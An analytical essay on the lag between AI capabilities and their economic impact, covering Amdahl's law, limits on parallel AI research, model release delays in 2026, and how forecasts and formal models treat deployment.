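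Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that effects will lag behind capabilities. The figure of "decades" comes from the history of electricity and similar technologies, so it depends on AI being like them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI like past technologies, since its effects may be gradual only at first. But oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

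Others expect an even longer lag. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the change could take a century. He reasons that AI has given most people few tangible new goods and that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions.

AI's small effect on productivity so far doesn't show whether the lag will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a small effect, but people who expect rapid change can point out that electricity also had little measurable effect for decades before it transformed industry. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mostly on developments inside a few companies, and those would barely show up in national statistics.

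### AI companies as their own customers

If the historical lag shortens anywhere, it should shorten first at the companies that build AI, because they have almost none of the usual reasons for delay. They need no regulator's approval to use a model for their own programming, their staff are expert users, and they can test much of the model's work automatically.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In mid-2026 its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's production code, and output per engineer was about eight times what it had been two years before, according to *AI Has Started Building AI* (desty, 2026), a blog post on an Anthropic report. By September, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions, according to a securities filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). The article also reports that each engineer contributed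 over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision. The share had been under 1% in February.

These figures are strong evidence that an AI company can go from a working model to heavy use in a few months, but much weaker evidence about how fast the research is going. An AI model can write long programs where a person would write short ones, and engineers now ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write in 2024. The 26% relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading work under supervision is different from doing it alone. The company also has an interest in reporting impressive numbers.

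Even a true 45-fold increase in coding speed would speed up research much less. If a task takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. With *s* = 45:

| Share of the project's time spent on coding | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
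|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster the project becomes | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Researchers spend the rest of their time choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If Claude did 26% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

But the share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and if the ratings behind both numbers are sound, that rise is more important than the 26% itself. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and if it did everything, Amdahl's law would set no limit. The law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects. If code takes almost no effort to write, they can test ideas they would once have dropped, and some will be good.

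*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports less encouraging evidence on whether AI can do the rest. The researchers had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. The result may soon be out of date, since they plan to repeat the test with better models. But it suggests that a company can automate nearly all of its coding and still depend on people to decide which research is worth doing.

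Even if AI companies achieved recursive self-improvement, the two sides would disagree about what would follow. In his July talk, Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. This is possible, but rules often survive because someone benefits from them, and those people would also have AI to help them argue for keeping the rules.

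### Can AI shorten the lag for everyone else?

Much of the work of adopting AI is the kind that AI does. Someone has to connect it to a firm's databases, write instructions, test the results and train the staff. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and the engineers work directly with farmers on advice about pesticides. If AI can take over most of this work, small firms that can't hire such engineers could adopt it too.

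The time saved again depends on the steps AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a firm needs six years to reorganise around AI: two for software and data, two for retraining, and two for agreeing on new jobs and responsibilities. If AI does the software and data work almost instantly and halves the retraining time, the firm still needs about three years, two of them to reach agreement.

AI can also design new products faster, which should shorten the innovation gap most for software, because a firm can build, test and release a program without a factory. A new drug must still go through trials and approval. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials and approval take eight. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, and further improvements in AI drug discovery would not shorten it further.

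Kapoor and colleagues use clinical trials as an example of a bottleneck that people should try to remove, not just point out. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. COVID-19 vaccines are a precedent, since companies saved years by overlapping the usual stages. But some waiting is hard to avoid when researchers need to know a treatment's long-term effects.

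### Limits on parallel research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why running millions of AI researchers at once might speed up progress less than is commonly argued. A second factory can double the number of robots made, but a second research team adds no new discovery if it makes the same one as the first. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

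Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds this limit to the usual models of growth. In simplified form:

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can usefully run in parallel)

Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but can give only 50,000 of them useful work that others aren't already doing. It would get more done by finding better ways to divide and combine the work, but not by adding another million researchers.

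One cause of the limit is that some experiments depend on the results of others. Six rounds of month-long experiments, each building on the last, take six months. A thousand teams could try more variations in each round and would probably find a better answer, but they would still need six months unless the experiments ran faster. The other cause is coordination, because researchers have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work, and copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots.

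What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly the capacity for parallel work improves:

- If it grows at least as fast as research effort, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

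Nobody knows which case applies. AIs that do research have some advantages over humans. A new copy starts with everything earlier copies knew, so it doesn't need years of education. Each copy may also become a better researcher, which would help even if the number of useful copies is fixed. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this on a large scale, the limit on parallel work is a good reason to be unsure about a research explosion, but not to rule one out.

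### Building things

Physical construction adds its own delays. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Some expect molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of AI taking over research. To check such a claim, someone would have to choose one technology, specify the number of AI workers and the machines they control, and estimate how long each step would take.

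Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that its energy production could double in weeks, far faster than solar power has ever grown. Epoch AI knows of no other public attempt at such a calculation. The result suggests that physics alone doesn't require deployment to take decades, but the calculation begins with the robots already built. Getting to that point from today's factories would take mines, machine tools, land and permits. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry than in offices.

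### Harm without wide use

Most benefits of AI require many people to use it well, but one person can cause some of the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight Institute. They argue that AI will affect jobs slowly because it will diffuse slowly. Their argument that society can manage misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company.

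Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones and, through Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, a criminal could have tried it the same day.

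Deployment lag makes this problem worse, because defenders have to deploy their fixes. If 100,000 organisations run a program with a serious flaw, and half of those still exposed install the repair each month, 12,500 are still exposed after three months, and an attacker needs only one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves.

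They still prefer strengthening defences to restricting models. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that search for software flaws faster than any person could, and these programs have become core tools for defenders. The early internet is a less comforting precedent, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Hacking is also close to the worst case, because the attack itself is software. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can put checks on each of these.

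### Release delays in 2026

During 2026, governments and AI companies' own safety tests began to hold up new models:

| Model | What happened | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic restricted it in April, then released a model of the same class with added safeguards on 9 June | Two months |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw them on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July | 19 days |
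| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited the initial release at the government's request | Not clear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | A few weeks |

The two government cases come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order had asked companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary on paper, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

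These delays partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because Mythos Preview met more restrictions for being more capable, which shows that rising capability can tighten the limits on deployment as well as loosen them. But a delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a process that takes decades. It matters more for security, because defenders can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. They have little time to do so, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, in cybersecurity, models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best models.

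A company that postpones a public release can usually keep using the model in its own research. Release delays therefore lengthen the lag for customers but don't necessarily slow AI companies' own work, where the lag was already shortest.

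## How to allow for the lag in estimates of AI's impact

Most published AI forecasts estimate when a capability will arrive, so anyone who wants to know when it will have an effect has to add a lag. The length of the lag depends on what the forecast already includes and which effect is being estimated. It may be a few months for research inside an AI company and several decades for heavy industry.

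### What the forecasts date

The largest published survey of AI researchers excludes adoption from its forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

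An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations ought to be close. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and don't know its cause. It would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event, but respondents may have thought of the two as less closely connected. Other differences between the questions may also have mattered. Before answering, the occupations group had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then do the same for a job they expected to be among the last. The format of the tasks question also affected the answers. Researchers asked for the year by which the chance would be 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34.

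The researchers' estimates of 2047 and 2116 are both dates for feasibility, so the 69 years between them are not an estimate of deployment lag. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* comes close to reading them that way when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question excluded. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, makes a case for pooling the two sets of answers. Pooling would produce a date between the two, which would also be for feasibility.

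The survey is also three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says results from a 2024 round are "coming soon", but 2023 remains the latest round with published dates. The all-tasks date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so 2047 may no longer reflect researchers' views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a more recent estimate on 25 November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but these forecasters use the term for different events:

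| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost | Must be on sale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | No | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | No | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | Yes | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
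| Legg, minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks that most people typically do | None given | No | 65% before 2028 |

None of these events requires anyone to use the system.

The panel's median dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree such a system exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

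The definition's cost limit also allows a system that costs five times as much as a person, but few firms would replace staff with such a system. Much of the diffusion gap could therefore still lie ahead when the panel declares that AGI has arrived. The innovation gap would be over, because the definition requires the system to be on sale.

Legg's bar is much lower. A system could do what most people typically do and still be a poor substitute for an experienced lawyer. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects *full* AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. His estimate and the panel's could therefore both be right.

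Definitions don't fully explain why forecasts differ. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This is a more demanding standard than the panel's, yet the date is about twenty years earlier. The requirement that a product be on sale can't account for a gap that large, so the two groups must also disagree about how soon AI will become capable enough.

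Recent evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts are too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

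But good short-term forecasts of test scores don't settle the longer-term question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what will happen afterward.

### How formal models treat deployment

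The best-known formal models of AI progress mostly leave deployment delay out, or include only a small part of it.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI model, mainly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and when a developer could afford it. The other main inputs are how fast algorithms improve, the price of computing and the willingness to spend. Deployment delay isn't one of them, so the result is a date when somebody could train the model. A reader who wants a date for its impact has to add an estimate of the lag.

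Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model mainly estimates takeoff speed, measured as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. Davidson counts a task as one AI could "readily" do only if firms could profitably hand it to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. This allowance for deployment is part of the definition, and the model doesn't add it to its results as a lag. A different allowance would move both the start and the end of the interval, so its length might hardly change. Davidson also distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast their impact grows, which depends much more on deployment decisions.

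GATE, a model from Epoch AI, comes closer to real-world effects because it tracks the whole economy. Spending on AI buys computing power, which automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more AI. In the core equations, AI workers can take over a task as soon as developers have enough computing power to automate it, so the waiting time is zero. GATE does make it expensive to build things quickly. For ordinary capital, such as factories and machines, the rule is

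spending = new capital + *a* × (new capital)² / (2 × existing capital)

where *a* is an adjustment time. If *a* is one year and investors spend as much in a year as all existing capital is worth, they get new capital worth only 73% of what they spent. (The documentation puts the *loss* at around 70%, but the formula implies a loss of 27%.)

The setting in GATE most like a deployment lag controls whether workers can change tasks. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks that AI can't do. The optional alternative stops them from moving at all. Epoch AI considers neither extreme realistic, and compares the two to see how much friction in changing tasks matters.

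A simplified calculation with GATE's labour equation suggests that how easily people can change jobs could matter a great deal. The equation treats tasks as complements, so too little labour on one task holds back the rest. In a simple case (an exponent of −1), total effective labour is the harmonic mean of the labour on each task. If AI provides unlimited labour for 80% of tasks and nobody can move, the total can rise to at most 5 times its old level. If everyone moves to the remaining fifth of tasks, each of those tasks has five times as many people, and the limit rises to 25 times the old level.

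The AI Futures Project's model predicts when milestones will be reached inside AI companies. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) already described the model as a way to predict capability milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down, and acknowledges that this was unclear before.

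The AI Futures model includes one delay within AI companies. When researchers find a better algorithm, they have to train a new model with it before they can benefit. Adding this step made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a member of the team, also sets a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks the model may have missed. These corrections are probably sensible, but they don't account for how long hospitals or factories will take to adopt AI.

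Assumptions about capability can move forecast dates as much as a long deployment lag would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one parameter of the AI Futures model could shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially.

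Partly because of this problem, the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, put the speed-up at 2 times in August 2026 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. He expected the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If it doubled every 3.5 months, it would take about 15 months. The new method is less sensitive, but it depends heavily on employees' estimates of their own speed-up, which programmers have misjudged before.

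### A forecast by route

A forecaster can keep one distribution for the capability and add a different lag for each route by which it could have an effect. Suppose the capability is AI that can do most of a skilled professional's computer work. The forecaster gives a 25% chance that it arrives in 2028, 50% for 2032 and 25% for 2042. Each route then has a quick, a middle and a slow lag, also with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%:

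| Route | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside AI companies | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Software sold to existing users | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Licensed professions | 5 years | 12 years | 25 years |
| Physical industry | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

These numbers are invented, but they are based on real cases. Anthropic estimated that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. AI weather models took about three years to reach official forecasters. The MASAI trial of breast screening took nearly five years to produce its final results, before most hospitals could act on them. American factories had electric motors for nearly forty years before productivity surged.

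If the lag is independent of the capability date, each route has nine possible outcomes. For the licensed professions, the earliest is 2028 + 5 = 2033, with a probability of 25% × 25%, or about 6%. The next is 2032 + 5 = 2037, with a probability of 50% × 25%, or 12.5%. Adding up the outcomes in order of date, the total passes 50% in 2044. The same calculation for every route gives:

| Route | Median date of a large effect | Chance by 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
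|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside AI companies | 2033 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Software sold to existing users | 2035 | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Licensed professions | 2044 | 6% | 56% | 94% |
| Physical industry | 2052 | 0% | 19% | 63% |

The first large effect follows the shortest route, so its median date is 2033. The date of an economy-wide effect depends on how much of the economy has to change. Suppose the four routes in the table account for 1%, 19%, 30% and 50% of output, in that order. AI then can't affect more than half of output until it reaches physical industry, where the median date is 2052. If a fifth of output is enough, the date is about 2035. The same capability forecast is therefore compatible with both "AI will have a large effect by 2033" and "AI won't transform the economy before 2050".

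The physical row is the weakest. Factories and building sites also need robots, so the lag for that route may start later than the lag for office work. Epoch AI has pointed out that people rarely estimate how long it would take to build a particular physical technology with AI labour. Past engineers have made useful calculations about technologies that did not yet exist. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, but he did not show when it would happen.

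The routes may also affect one another. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems will arrive sooner and could shorten the remaining lags. In the middle case, the capability arrives in 2032 and physical industry changes in 2052. If much better AI appears in 2036 and halves the remaining 16 years, physical industry changes in 2044 instead.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, which is its shortest route to impact. Lifland and colleagues cite a recent METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the AI Futures Project calculates from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The estimate is uncertain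 and covers one company, but it fits the expectation that AI will affect AI research before the wider economy, since its effect on national productivity is still hard to detect.

### How much a slow step can hold back

Halving every remaining delay is a generous assumption, because AI may speed up some steps and not others. If a share *s* of the work goes no faster than before, the total speed-up can't exceed

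1/*s*

This limit follows from Amdahl's law, because the slow share takes as long as before even if AI does everything else instantly. For *s* = 0.2 the ceiling is 5:

| How many times faster AI makes the other 80% | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster the whole becomes | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of design and two years of waiting for inspections. Making design ten times as fast would cut the project to 2.8 years. Making design instant would save only another 0.8 years, less than the year saved by halving the wait for inspections.

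The formula gives the greatest possible speed-up, so both sides of the argument about advanced AI can use it. It rules out instant change, but it allows a process that once took 40 years to shrink to eight. In the middle case above, if AI can't shorten a fifth of the 16 years left in 2036, physical industry can't change before 2039, which is still 13 years earlier than the original date.

The hard part is estimating *s*, which has to be a share of the total time, not of the tasks or the cost. If everyone waits six months for a signature, it counts as six months, however little it costs. An expensive job may count for nothing if it runs alongside something slower. The bottleneck can also lie outside the work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names shortages of data and energy as possible reasons for AI progress to slow before 2030.

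The value of *s* can also change. People can move to the slow step, as workers do in GATE's default setting, where the ceiling in the example was 25 instead of 5. They can also overlap steps, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did, or drop an unnecessary step. A forecaster who uses the formula should therefore say who could change the slow step and whether they would want to.

### Common errors

The simplest error is to add the same average lag to every forecast. In the invented example, adding 20 years to the median capability date gives 2052 for every kind of impact. That date is right for physical industry but 19 years too late for AI research. It would also be badly misleading for someone preparing for AI-assisted hacking, which doesn't need wide adoption.

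Adding a single lag to a milestone's date also assumes that AI has little impact before the milestone. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave, on average, a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They evidently expect AI well short of AGI to have large effects, so adding a lag to their AGI date would put AI's impact decades later than they do.

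Forecasters can also count part of the lag twice. The panel's forecast is for AGI that is already on sale, so adding the 32-year median that Gross and colleagues found from first laboratory test to widespread use would count the innovation gap, the time before first sale, again. Their 18-year median from first sale to widespread use is a better match, although it comes from cars, light bulbs and power stations. Forecasts of the economic effects themselves, such as those collected in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), need no extra lag because a proper answer already allows for slow adoption.

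It is also a mistake to infer weak capability from a few years of slow adoption. Suppose someone thinks today's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. Because firms need time to reorganise, suppose also that strong AI has a 90% chance of leaving national productivity flat for its first three years, and weak AI a 99% chance. Three flat years would then raise the probability that AI is weak from 50% to only 52%. The evidence becomes much stronger with time. If strong AI had a 30% chance of leaving productivity flat for 15 years, and weak AI a 95% chance, 15 flat years would raise the probability that AI is weak from 50% to 76%.

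The reasons people aren't using a system also matter. Adoption figures count a firm as a non-user whether it tried AI on its own work and gave it up or is still waiting for its lawyers to approve a trial. Only the firm that tried AI has learned something about what the system can do.
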